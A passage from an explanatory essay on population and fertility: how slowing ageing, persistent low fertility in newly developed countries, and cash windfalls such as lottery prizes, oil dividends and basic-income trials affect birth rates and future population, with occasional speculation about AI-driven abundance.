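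More argues that longer lives would barely affect world population because treatment would probably be expensive and so come first to rich countries, whose populations are already peaking or falling. AI-driven abundance would weaken this argument, because very cheap treatment would soon reach the poor countries where birth rates are highest. It would prevent few deaths there at first, since these populations are young, but the effect would grow as large generations reached old age.

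Over longer periods, fertility affects population size far more than mortality does. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, by Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, projects population with mortality continuing to fall whatever happens to births. The world has 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if its TFR settles at about 1.5, and 33 to 37 billion if it settles at about 2.5.

### Fewer deaths as a remedy for decline

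The extra survivors may be welcome in a country that is losing people. Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov (2025), in *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, compared two ways to slow population decline by 2050. In one projection, each country's death rates dropped at once to those of Japan, where life expectancy is over 84 years. In the other, fertility rose at once to replacement level. Both projections used UN data and left out migration.

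The main result concerns 13 European countries whose combined population would fall from 267.3 million to 233.5 million by 2050, a loss of 33.8 million. With replacement fertility, they would have 253.2 million people. With Japanese mortality, they would have 265.6 million, a loss of only 1.7 million. The table gives these totals and figures for some individual countries, in millions.

| | 2021 | 2050, no change | 2050, Japan's mortality | 2050, replacement fertility |
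|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 European countries | 267.3 | 233.5 | 265.6 | 253.2 |
| Russia | 145.5 | 129.7 | 148.6 | 140.0 |
| Poland | 38.4 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Italy | 59.4 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 55.9 |
| South Korea | 51.8 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| China | 1,425.9 | 1,327.4 | 1,412.8 | 1,511.1 |

Lower mortality helps most where many people die early. In Russia, male life expectancy is only 64 years in the data, so matching Japan's mortality would prevent a very large number of deaths. It would prevent few in Italy and South Korea, where people already live almost as long as the Japanese.

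The 13 countries are a favourable selection, all of them formerly communist, from Russia and Ukraine to Czechia and Estonia. Poland, Germany, Italy and Spain would also lose more than 5 per cent of their population by 2050, and in all four, replacement fertility would do more than Japanese mortality to offset the loss. Gietel-Basten and colleagues found that lower mortality had the larger effect in 28 of the roughly 80 countries and territories they list. Their recommendation therefore suits eastern Europe but not every country with a shrinking population.

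Lower mortality also adds more people than higher fertility over a short horizon. It immediately keeps more adults of every age alive, while higher fertility at first adds only children, few of whom would have children of their own by 2050. After that, a country with replacement-level fertility would stop shrinking once its age structure had settled, while a country with Japan's death rates and 1.5 children per woman would still lose about 1.1 per cent of its people a year.

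Gietel-Basten and colleagues present both projections as yardsticks, not forecasts. Lower mortality is more likely than a return to replacement fertility. In 2022, 1.1 million people under 75 in the EU died of preventable or treatable causes, and several countries have raised life expectancy quickly. No government knows how to raise fertility back to replacement level.

### Twenty more healthy years

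Matching Japan would take better healthcare and healthier living, but not slower ageing. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley consider a treatment that would slow ageing. It delays age-related decline by 20 years without changing how long the decline lasts, so people gain 20 years of life, all in good health.

If lives lengthen from 80 to 100 years, the population ends up about 25 per cent larger than it would have been. But if everyone took the treatment from 2050, world population would still peak, in about 2100 instead of 2086, and then decline as before. The extra people would accumulate slowly, because relatively few people will be in their seventies and eighties in 2050. The full effect would come just after 2100, when the largest generations, born in the 2010s, reached the end of their longer lives.

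Kuruc and Manley consider this larger population an advantage. They estimate that it would add about 25 per cent to income per person, because more people would produce more ideas and share the cost of things like roads. They expect a further gain of 25 per cent because a larger share of the population could work. If a working life lengthens from 40 to 60 years, the workforce grows by 50 per cent and the population by only 25 per cent. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives a gain of only 20 per cent, however, not the 25 per cent they report. This second gain also depends on people working until about 80, and it would largely disappear if AI did most of the work.

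Kuruc and Manley's ethical argument does not depend on these economic estimates. Some philosophers doubt that creating an extra happy person makes the world better, but nearly all accept that it is good to give an existing person more happy years. Slowing ageing adds years of life without adding people, so they argue that it has value under both views. They add that if people had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer, nobody would seriously propose making them age 20 years earlier.

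More makes a similar point with a doctor who refuses to cure a child's pneumonia because the child might later step on people's toes. If preventing crowding justified withholding a treatment for ageing, it would also justify withholding existing medicine from the old. These are strong arguments against keeping people mortal to limit the population. They don't rule out crowding, and show only that any limit should apply to births rather than lifespans.

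### Limiting births instead of lives

The longer people lived, the further births would have to fall to keep the population from growing. A population of 10 billion people who live to 150 stays constant at about 67 million births a year, half the present number. Two generations at 1.5 children per woman would bring births down that far, and fertility could then return to replacement level. But if everyone alive today gained the longer lifespan at once, the population would rise to nearly 15 billion before it came back down.

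Negligible senescence is harder to accommodate. Kuruc and Manley think people may eventually gain almost complete control over ageing. They say that if fertility stopped falling and most people chose not to age, the population would grow linearly and fairly slowly. Growth would be linear only if fertility settled at replacement level. Growth of 130 million people a year would be nearly twice as fast as today's in absolute numbers and would add another 8.2 billion people every 63 years. Kuruc and Manley suggest that people who choose not to age could be required to offset the environmental harm they cause others.

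Even without ageing, accidents and some diseases would kill people. If the risk of death stayed at one in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult, life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. If births also stayed at today's 130 million a year, the population would grow for thousands of years towards 130 billion. Holding it at 10 billion would allow only 10 million births a year, about one-thirteenth of the present number.

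## Do newly developed countries stay at low fertility?

Most of the world's people live in countries that became richer within living memory or are still getting richer, so births there will have the largest effect on how many people there are to live longer lives. In nearly all of these countries that have reached replacement level so far, fertility has kept falling below it.

### Ten countries

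The table gives the latest total fertility rate (TFR) in ten such countries, roughly when the rate first fell below 2.1, and average income at that time. Incomes are rounded estimates in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for price differences. In most countries of northern and western Europe, the rate fell below 2.1 around 1970, when average income was about $15,000 to $20,000.

| Country | Latest TFR | First fell below 2.1 | Income per person then |
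|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | about 0.8 | around 1990 | $7,000 |
| South Korea | 0.90 (third quarter of 2026) | 1983 | $7,000 |
| China | 1.0 (2023) | around 1991 | under $4,000 |
| Chile | 1.03 (2024) | around 2000 | $13,000 |
| Colombia | 1.06 (2024) | late 2000s | $11,000 |
| Iran | 1.44 (2024) | around 2000 | $10,000 |
| Turkey | 1.48 (2024) | 2017 | $20,000 |
| Mexico | 1.6 (2020–22) | late 2010s | $17,000 |
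| Tunisia | 1.8 (2023) | around 2000 | $7,000 |
| India | 1.9 (2023) | around 2020 | $6,000 |

The Colombian, Iranian and Turkish figures come from a talk by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde that Pielke describes. He gave the Thai figure in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The Chinese and Tunisian rates are UN estimates, and the rest come from national statistics.

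The Asian countries and Tunisia reached low fertility when they were far poorer than Europe had been, while Mexico and Turkey reached it at about Europe's 1970 income. Income at that point is also a poor predictor of later fertility, since Chile and Colombia now have much lower fertility than India, which reached low fertility at about half the income they did.

None of the ten has made a lasting return to 2.1. Tunisia came closest, climbing back to about 2.4 in the early 2010s before falling again. The other declines have mostly continued. UN data in *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) show that between 2010 and 2023 the total fertility rate fell from 1.69 to 1.00 in China, from 1.84 to 1.17 in Chile and from 2.01 to 1.41 in Uruguay. France started level with Uruguay but fell only to 1.64. Tokyo, long known for low fertility, now has a higher rate than Mexico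 City, Bogotá or Santiago.

Sobotka's *Post-Transitional Fertility* had already found the same in countries that finished their transitions earlier, where yearly fertility usually kept falling after it dropped below replacement level.

### A model of 236 countries

*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), a paper for the *Annual Review of Economics*, fits a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model assumes that one hidden influence moves fertility everywhere at once, though more strongly in some countries than in others. It assigns the remaining long-run movement to a separate trend for each country.

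The common influence peaked in 1978. What lowers fertility today is the separate trends, of which 219 point downward.

The trends are separate in a statistical sense, but that doesn't rule out a shared cause. A shared cause is the obvious suspicion when 219 of 236 trends point the same way, and a model with a single common influence could easily miss a cause that reaches different countries at different times. *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on the paper, suggests birth control as a cause of the 1978 peak, with lags, because contraception has been harder to get in practice than many accounts imply.

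Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also compared recent birth counts with the UN's projections. The 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. That implies the UN expected nearly 18 million births in those countries, or about 13 per cent of the world total, so the shortfall is only 1.2 per cent of births worldwide. The comparison leaves out the countries where most of the world's babies are born.

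Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast that the world's population will peak near 9 billion around 2056. As a rough check, if today's growth of just over 70 million a year fell steadily to zero by 2056, it would add about 1.1 billion people and the peak would be nearer 9.4 billion. For the peak to be 9 billion, either there are fewer births now than the UN thinks, or births must fall faster over the next decade or two. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick believe there are fewer births now, and the 37 countries are their best evidence.

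They acknowledge that their long-run expectations are guesses. They expect a small rebound as women stop postponing births, and not much more without a large change in society.

| Region | Expected TFR | Size of each generation compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | about 1 | 48% |
| Latin America | about 1.2 | 57% |
| Northern Europe | perhaps 1.5 | 71% |
| Very religious societies | 1.8 | 86% |

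They blame East Asia's low fertility on unequal gender norms and intense school competition. They think Latin America also has unequal gender norms, along with weak economic growth. They add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could change all of this.

### The modernity conjecture

According to IntelliNews, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that explanations such as income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation did not adequately explain the pattern. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. That left changes in preferences and social norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction".

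They then conjecture that low fertility comes from what they call modernity itself. In a society of large organisations and formal credentials, people give up a lot to have a third child and little by having none. Women's roles outside the home have also changed more than men's roles inside it. This way of life has spread to countries that are still fairly poor, bringing small families with it. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) makes the point in economic terms in *The Luxury of Children*, arguing that children have gone from a necessity to a luxury.

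Part of the argument is that children come in whole numbers, so a couple facing a slightly higher cost either has the third child or doesn't. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that very little is needed to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. "Very little" may understate the change, which amounts to 50 fewer children for every 100 women.

*Are fertility rates falling because of social comparisons?* (Eberly, Mahler and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the emphasis on credentials. It describes an "educational arms race" in which parents spend heavily to keep their children ahead of other people's, and so have fewer children. If much of the cost of a child is the cost of competing, economic growth doesn't reduce it, because competing parents get richer too.

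Modernity in this sense is too broad to explain low fertility. Nearly every country with low fertility is modern, but France and Sweden were also full of large organisations and formal credentials in 2010, when their TFRs were close to 2. The conjecture needs a measure of modernity that rose after 2010, and it doesn't have one yet. It does predict that if AI did most of the work and credentials no longer led to jobs, a large part of the cost of a third child should disappear.

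### How well the world counts its babies

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that humanity is probably below replacement for the first time, whereas the UN expects this to happen decades from now. Much of the disagreement comes from small differences between estimates. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three estimates of the world's TFR: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. World replacement level is about 2.2, so the highest estimate is slightly above replacement and the lowest is about equal to it.

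The date when world fertility falls below replacement also depends on the threshold used. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) reports a UN projection that the world rate will drop below 2.1 around 2050. But 2.1 is the replacement level for rich countries. If the decline is steady, the projected rate would pass 2.2 in the early 2030s.

Fernández-Villaverde has also changed his estimate of when the world fell below replacement fertility. In May 2024 he put it at 2023, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024). In November 2026 he put it at 2025. Nobody can date the fall to within a few years using existing data.

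Fernández-Villaverde and Guner warn that fertility statistics are weaker for Africa than for other regions, and that recent surveys suggest some African countries may already have lower fertility than the UN estimates. Many African births are never officially registered, so demographers rely on interviews in which women list the children they have had. Africa has about a third of the world's births, so if the UN overcounted African births by 6 or 7 per cent, correcting that alone would lower the world fertility rate from 2.25 to about 2.2.

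Latin America is a better test because its registers are good. Fernández-Villaverde collects the official counts every year. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three*, he first noticed in 2019 that the UN was too optimistic. The gap between the official counts and the UN's figures has grown since.

Some forecasts fall between those of the UN and the Global Burden of Disease project, a large health-statistics collaboration. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) trains a neural network on countries' past fertility and uses it to project 15 years ahead, without assuming any recovery. Across 130 countries and territories, it projects more populations below 1.5 births per woman than the UN does, but fewer below 1.3 than the Global Burden of Disease project. A simpler statistical model trained on the same data gives similar results.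 In both models, fertility tends to rise only from levels below about 1.5, while the UN's method uses a higher threshold and projects larger rises below it. The UN's projections therefore look somewhat too high, although this evidence extends only to about 2040.

### Why later declines run faster

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner measured the demographic transition in 186 countries over more than 250 years. They used the crude birth rate, yearly births per 1,000 people, because records of it go back much further than those of the TFR. For each country they fitted a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and estimated from the data when the decline began and ended.

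Denmark's birth rate fell from 1886 to 1983, by 0.20 births per thousand people a year. Turkey's fell from 1959 to 2009, three times as fast. Ethiopia's decline began in 1994 and is faster still, at 0.69 a year. On average, completed declines took more than 150 years if they began before 1870, about 90 years if they began late in the nineteenth century and 35 years if they began between 1960 and 1990.

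Averages of completed declines exaggerate how much declines have sped up, because they include a country that started after 1990 only if it has already finished. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner therefore also calculated how long each country would take, at its own pace, to lose 20 births per thousand. Later declines are still much faster by this measure, which includes unfinished ones.

The average income at which birth rates began to fall did not drift down for most of a century. It was $2,923 per person for countries where the decline started in 1870–1900 and $2,844 for those where it started in 1960–1990. Only the countries that started after 1990 were clearly poorer, at $1,371. The larger change is that from 1960 starting incomes varied enormously, with some countries beginning while very poor and others while rich. Death rates, by contrast, began to fall at steadily lower incomes, probably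 because countries could get vaccines and sanitation from abroad.

Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, also find only a loose link between development and falling fertility. Richer, healthier and better-schooled countries have lower fertility, but over the last 60 years, the countries that improved most on these measures were not, on average, the ones where fertility fell most. Fertility fell more than progress on these measures would predict in parts of Asia and Latin America, and less in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

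If local development doesn't determine when fertility falls, influence from other countries might. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tested this by estimating the chance that a country whose fertility decline had not yet begun would begin it in a given year. With income as the only predictor, the model fitted poorly, scoring 0.08 on a scale where higher is better. Adding the number of countries that had already started raised the score to 0.36. Earlier starters had the strongest effect when they were close both on the map and in language, and almost none when they were close in only one of these ways. Distance from Great Britain, an early industrial country, predicted the start dates about as well as the full network did.

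They call this contagion, and ideas about family size probably do spread that way. But neighbouring countries with similar languages also share religions, laws and trading partners, and may respond to the same events at the same time. The running total of countries that started earlier can only rise, so it may also reflect anything else that spread during the twentieth century, such as the pill or television. The results show that income alone is a bad predictor, but not that small families spread from one country to another.

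The test also concerns when fertility starts to fall, not how low it goes. If norms do spread, though, a country whose fertility starts falling now may copy the family size of South Korea or Italy today, whereas countries that started earlier could only copy people who still had three or four children. That would make a pause at replacement level less likely for India than it was for France.

### When growth outruns family life

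Claudia Goldin's *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (2024) gives a more specific account of why fertility falls so low in countries that develop fast. It compares six countries that grew fairly steadily through the twentieth century (Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) with six that stagnated and then grew very fast after the 1950s (Greece, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Portugal and Spain). The fast growers had higher fertility around 1970 but lower fertility by the mid-1980s, and by the late 1990s all six had converged to about 1.3 children per woman.

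In her explanation, men hold on to old family arrangements longer than women because they gain more from them. Habits at home have time to adjust when an economy changes slowly, but when it changes within one generation, careers open to women while their husbands still expect the kind of household their fathers had.

Her model starts from the family size people inherit as a norm. It then adds the size that current incomes would lead them to choose, which is smaller when incomes are higher. Everyone's wishes are a blend of the two, and men put more weight on the inherited norm. The ratio of the number of children men want to the number women want is then

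*F*ₘ / *F*_f = (*y*₂₀ / *y*₀)^[*δ*(*α*ₘ − *α*_f)]

where *y*₂₀ / *y*₀ is how many times income has multiplied between a person's birth and the age of 20, *δ* is how strongly income lowers desired family size, and *α*ₘ and *α*_f are the weights that men and women put on tradition. Without growth the ratio is one and couples agree. The actual number of children is a weighted average of the two wishes, and the woman's wish counts for more when her husband does less at home.

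For illustration, suppose the inherited norm is three children, *δ* is 0.5, and the weights on tradition are 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. If income grows 1.6-fold, men want 2.7 children and women 2.5. If it grows 4.5-fold, men want 2.2 and women 1.6. With the larger increase, couples have about 1.8 children if husbands do a fifth as much housework and care as their wives, and 2.2 if they share this work equally.

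The factor of 4.5 is South Korea's growth between a girl's birth in 1980 and her marriage around 2005. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of Korean women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24 to 51 per cent. The gap in housework also fits. Women do about three hours more unpaid work a day than men in Japan and Italy, but less than one hour more in Sweden and Denmark. Goldin also found lower fertility where this gap was wider in a larger set of 20 countries.

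In *The Downside of Fertility*, Goldin (2025) extends the argument to India, Brazil and Mexico, whose fertility has followed similar paths. She suggests that women there have gained more say over marriage and births but need to be confident that a husband will do his part. India fits the argument less well because so few women there do paid work.

There are other reasons to doubt Goldin's model. It implies that disagreement should ease once growth slows, but growth in Italy and Japan slowed about 30 years ago and fertility in both is still very low. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) found that the largest cause of people intending to have fewer children than a decade earlier was that fewer believed men or women need children for a fulfilled life. Changes in who does the housework mattered little. PRB, an American population research organisation, points out that nobody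 has shown the link between gender equality and fertility to be causal. Goldin's account explains well why fertility fell further in Korea and Spain than in Denmark in the 1990s, but it explains the Nordic decline since 2010 less well.

If she is right, rapid growth from AI would reduce births in countries that are still poor, at least for a generation. If incomes rose fourfold in ten years, habits at home would have even less time to adjust than they did in South Korea. This prediction depends on women's gains coming through careers, as they did in the twentieth century.

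### South Korea's rise

South Korea is the most closely watched exception. Its TFR rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives 0.95 for September 2026. There were 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, 14.3 per cent more than a year earlier and the fastest growth since records began in 1981. The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

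In the third quarter, births rose by 12.1 per cent and the TFR by about 11 per cent, from 0.81 to 0.90. The TFR does not depend on how many women there are, so nearly all of the increase in births comes from women having babies at a higher rate, and very little from the larger number of women in their thirties.

It is unclear whether they will have more babies over their lives. The average age of Korean mothers rose by nearly 0.2 years annually in the decade to 2023. Postponement at that speed lowers the TFR by almost a fifth, so without it the 2023 rate would have been about 0.88. The end of postponement could account for most of the recent rise in the TFR without any woman having a larger family. It probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the average age was still rising slowly in 2024. Couples who put off weddings during the pandemic are probably also adding a temporary surge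 in births.

*1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (김, 2026) reports official figures that give mixed evidence on whether the rise in births is only people catching up. Women in their thirties account for about 85 per cent of September's rise in the TFR, which fits catching up. First children made up 63.4 per cent of births, slightly more than a year before, which implies that first births rose by about 14 per cent and second and later births by about 10 per cent. People who were only catching up on marriage would not have second and later children so soon.

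Few unmarried women in the country have children, so changes in marriages tend to show up in births a year or two later. Marriages fell by 11.7 per cent in September, but the drop is less worrying than it looks because they had jumped by 20 per cent the previous September and the Chuseok holiday left fewer working days this year. First marriages still rose over the quarter. However, marriages grew by only 3.4 per cent over the nine months, so births are unlikely to keep growing by 14 per cent a year.

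The safest explanation for most of the rise is a change in the timing of births, though some of it may be a real gain of uncertain size. Even if the whole rise were real, its effect on population would be modest. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner calculate that, with a life expectancy of 85, South Korea's births could sustain only a population 61 per cent smaller than today's. At the 2026 pace of about 290,000 births a year, that population would still be 52 per cent smaller.

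### Israel, Central Asia and Africa

Israel has never had low fertility, so it is not a case of recovery. Its TFR is about 2.9. Selection, through the growing Haredi population, explains part of this but not most of it. If one in eight women of childbearing age is Haredi and has 6.2 children, everyone else averages about 2.4. Israel is therefore the best evidence that a rich country full of large organisations and university degrees can stay above replacement, and a real problem for the modernity conjecture. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick would presumably reply that the cause is religion, which in Israel affects many people who are not Haredi. No other rich country has stayed above replacement in this way, and nobody knows how to copy Israel.

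Central Asia has had the world's largest genuine rebound in fertility. Kazakhstan's TFR fell to 1.8 in 1999, after the Soviet collapse, and reached 3.3 in 2021. Part of the rise came from couples having children they had put off during the 1990s. Part came from the emigration of many ethnic Russians and Germans, who had small families, as Kazakhs went from about 40 per cent of the population in 1989 to 70 per cent in 2021. But a 1999 survey put the fertility of ethnic Kazakhs at about 2.5, so the national rate could not have reached 3.3 unless they had also started having more children. Incomes rose and religion and tradition revived over the same period, and researchers have not separated their effects. The rate has since dropped to about 2.8. Kazakhstan shows that fertility can recover from below replacement and stay above it for nearly two decades, but it had a recent tradition of large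 families, which South Korea, China and Chile no longer have.

In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, surveys around 2000 showed fertility decline stopping at four, five or more children per woman. These pauses on the way down are no sign of a recovery. The demographer Bruno Schoumaker re-examined the surveys and found that some of the apparent stalls came from errors, such as women leaving out or misdating recent births, while others were real. Kebede, Goujon and Lutz (2019) linked the stalls to economic crises in the 1980s, which interrupted the schooling of girls who would be having children 15 or 20 years later.

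That explanation fits Vogl's finding, from surveys in 33 African countries, that fertility falls from one generation to the next as women's schooling rises. If it is right, the stalls only delayed the decline, which should resume wherever girls' schooling has. Ethiopia's rapid fall suggests that African countries can move as fast as Asian ones did. How soon the others follow matters far more to world population than changes in South Korea's birth rate. A 5 per cent change in African births is over two million babies a year, more than seven times the number born in South Korea.

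## What more money and free time do to the number of births

In nearly every country that has become rich, people became rich because their hourly pay rose. Higher pay gives parents more to spend on children, but it also means they give up more income for each hour they take from work to care for them. If AI brought abundance without jobs, people would have the money without giving up pay to raise children, which no country has yet experienced. On a small scale, lottery prizes, oil dividends, lost jobs and remote work have changed people's income or free time without raising their hourly pay, and economists have used them to estimate how money and time each affect births.

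### Becker's model

In Gary Becker's 1960 model, more income should lead people to have more children if the price of a child stays the same, just as it leads them to buy larger homes. Economists call this the income effect, and they call anything people want more of as they get richer a normal good.

Higher wages also raise the price of a child, because much of that price is the parent's time. Suppose a child takes 10,000 hours that a parent would otherwise spend in paid work, plus $200,000 of goods such as food, housing and schooling. At a wage of $30 an hour, the parent gives up $300,000 in pay, so the child costs $500,000. At $60 an hour, the lost pay doubles to $600,000 and the child costs $800,000. A cash transfer that made the parent just as rich would leave the price at $500,000. The table assumes a working life of 80,000 hours.

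| | Lifetime income | Price of a child | Price as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of $30 | $2.4 million | $500,000 | 21% |
| Wage of $60 | $4.8 million | $800,000 | 17% |
| Wage of $30 and a $2.4 million transfer | $4.8 million | $500,000 | 10% |
| No paid work and a $4.8 million transfer | $4.8 million | $200,000 | 4% |

After the pay rise, a child takes a smaller share of income but costs 60 per cent more relative to things that take little time, such as a better car, so births could rise or fall. After the transfer, births should rise if children are a normal good.

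AI abundance would resemble the transfer if it replaced wages, and the pay rise if people kept their jobs and earned more. During a long transition, some people would be in each position. Robots could also directly lower the cost of a child. If they took over half of the hours of care, the cost to a parent earning $60 an hour would fall back to $500,000.

The last row of the table understates what parents would give up to have children, because the 10,000 hours would still come out of their free time, which is worth more when there is more to do with it.

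Becker also expected richer parents to increase their spending on each child faster than the number of children. Higher spending per child makes each additional child more expensive. If a couple decide that a child needs $400,000 of goods instead of $200,000, a third child costs them $200,000 more, even if prices stay the same.

### Lottery winners

A lottery prize comes closest to a pure transfer because it makes people richer without changing what their time is worth. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied about 77,000 Swedes aged 18 to 44 who took part in three lotteries. It compared only people with the same chance of winning a given prize, so luck alone decided who got more.

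A prize of one million kronor was worth about $140,000, or more than five years of a typical Swede's disposable income. Men had 0.056 more children over the next ten years for each million they won, an increase of 14 per cent. The estimate for women was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for men and women together was 0.033 more children per million.

Men who won had more children partly because they were more likely to marry. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or almost a third. Cesarini and colleagues attribute 20 to 40 per cent of the extra children to more years spent married. The effect on births differed between men and women mainly among winners over 35, probably because many of those women could no longer have children.

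An extra 100,000 kronor a year would move a Swedish household from the median income to about the 90th percentile. The estimate for men and women combined implies that a prize large enough to pay that much for 20 years would add only about 0.05 children per winner in the first ten years.

American lottery winners did not have more children. In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025) used tax records to follow more than 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in state lotteries. They compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones, and current winners with people who won years later. Births rose slightly in the year after a win, but after five years the total was the same as it would have been without the money. Only prizes above $1 million produced even a marginally significant increase.

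Most of the winners who had babies sooner had been childless. They were also much less likely than other new parents to work or study in the following years, so they seem to have used the money to stay home rather than to pay for childcare.

The effect was larger in Taiwan, where Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*, found that a prize of about $165,000 added 0.06 children within six years, an increase of roughly 20 per cent. Most of the extra births were first children. Winners who were already parents made the trade of number for quality that Becker described, spending more on the children they had. They were more likely to buy homes in neighbourhoods that send many students to top universities, and to pay for study abroad.

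Cesarini and colleagues put the three countries on one scale.

| Country | Extra children per $100,000 after five years | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | ± 0.018 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | ± 0.008 |
| United States | 0.001 | ± 0.009 |
| All three combined | 0.010 | ± 0.006 |

The combined figure means that if a hundred people each won $100,000, together they would have about one extra child within five years. The combined figure may be somewhat low, because the Taiwanese figure comes from a 2022 version of the study. The 2025 version implies about 0.036 over six years.

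These effects are small partly because the winners were already well into their childbearing years, at nearly 36 on average in the American sample. The percentage change in births for each 1 per cent increase in wealth is therefore a better guide to what lifelong wealth might do. Tsai and colleagues estimate it at 0.15 per cent. If that held at any scale, raising fertility from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman would take about nine times as much wealth. Abundance might provide that much, but in Taiwan the effect per dollar was smaller for the largest prizes, and in the American data the prizes seem to have had no lasting effect.

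A lottery also makes one person richer than the neighbours, while abundance would make everyone richer. In Sweden the extra marriages were mostly among men with below-median incomes, and Cesarini and colleagues give two explanations that they cannot separate with their data. One is that a man's chance of marrying depends on his rank among other men, in which case making everyone richer would change little. The other is that men need a certain level of security before they marry, in which case general wealth would raise marriage rates, and probably births. For a forecast about abundance, which explanation is right matters more than the exact size of the lottery effect.

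In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and the average winner received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled worker's pay. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that winners had an average of 0.18 more children than losers over the next 18 years. The Swedish prize was worth about as many years of income, but its effect over ten years was less than a fifth as large. Children could work on a Georgia farm, so more land may have made them more useful as well as more affordable.

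### Regular payments and the timing of births

People in an abundant economy would more likely receive a regular income than a single prize. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Children receive it too, so it slightly lowers the cost of each child as well as raising parents' income. An earlier study found that birth rates rose by about 13 per cent in the dividend's first years.

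Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, show that much of this rise came from women having children earlier. They compared Alaskan women with women in the rest of the country from 1976 to 2025, and separated the effect on when women had children from the effect on how many they had. The chance that a woman in her early twenties gave birth in a given year rose by about 1.7 percentage points, while the chance for older women fell.

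Women in the early cohorts had an average of about 0.1 more children over their lifetimes because of the dividend, with the largest gain among those born in the late 1960s. For women now starting to have children, the projected gain is close to zero. One possible reason is that the dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but bought less than a third as much in 2025.

The Alaska Department of Labor counted fewer than 9,000 births in 2025 for the first time since 1978. People leaving the state also lower that count, so it is weak evidence about family size.

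A shift to earlier births can mislead a government that watches yearly rates, because it produces the tempo effect in reverse. If an allowance lowered the average age at which women give birth by a tenth of a year every year for a decade, without changing family size, a TFR of 1.5 would rise to about 1.65 during that time and then return to 1.5.

Only completed family size shows whether a policy has led people to have more children or just to have them earlier, and it takes decades to observe. In Hungary, which gives parents generous loans and tax breaks, the total fertility rate rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, then fell below 1.4 by 2024. Some of the gain may last in completed family size, but yearly rates are not enough to tell how much.

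Kearney and Levine conclude that modest cash payments are unlikely to change fertility much. They expect a substantial change only if wider social and economic conditions make parenthood more appealing to each new cohort.

A recent American trial tested larger payments. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger payments had no detectable effect on births, on the wish to become pregnant or on the use of contraception.

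The trial could rule out a rise in births of more than about 15 per cent, but not a smaller one. It paid each recipient a total of $36,000, which would be expected to raise births by only about 4 per cent based on the Taiwanese lottery results. The trial's result is therefore consistent with either a small increase or no effect. Krause and colleagues also mention a shorter programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which gave randomly chosen households $400 a month during the pandemic and raised pregnancy rates.

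### When income depends on work

Finland's basic income experiment of 2017–18 gave unemployed people a payment they kept if they found a job. This raised their income but also their reward for working. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025) found that women who received the payment became less likely to have a child, while women whose partners received it became more likely.

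Becker's model predicts this pattern because a partner's payment adds to the household's money without increasing the income the woman would give up to care for a child. The experiment involved only 2,000 recipients and lasted two years, so the results rest on few births and may partly reflect changes in when people have children. Still, they suggest that a basic income could temporarily lower births if governments introduced it while jobs were still plentiful.

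Higher earnings for men generally raise births. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson studied parts of the United States where fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas from shale rock, raised the pay of men without college degrees. Births rose among both married and unmarried women, but marriages did not increase. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of family life and income from sources other than lotteries. Most of the studies on men found that higher income led to more children, while many of those on women found that it led to fewer.

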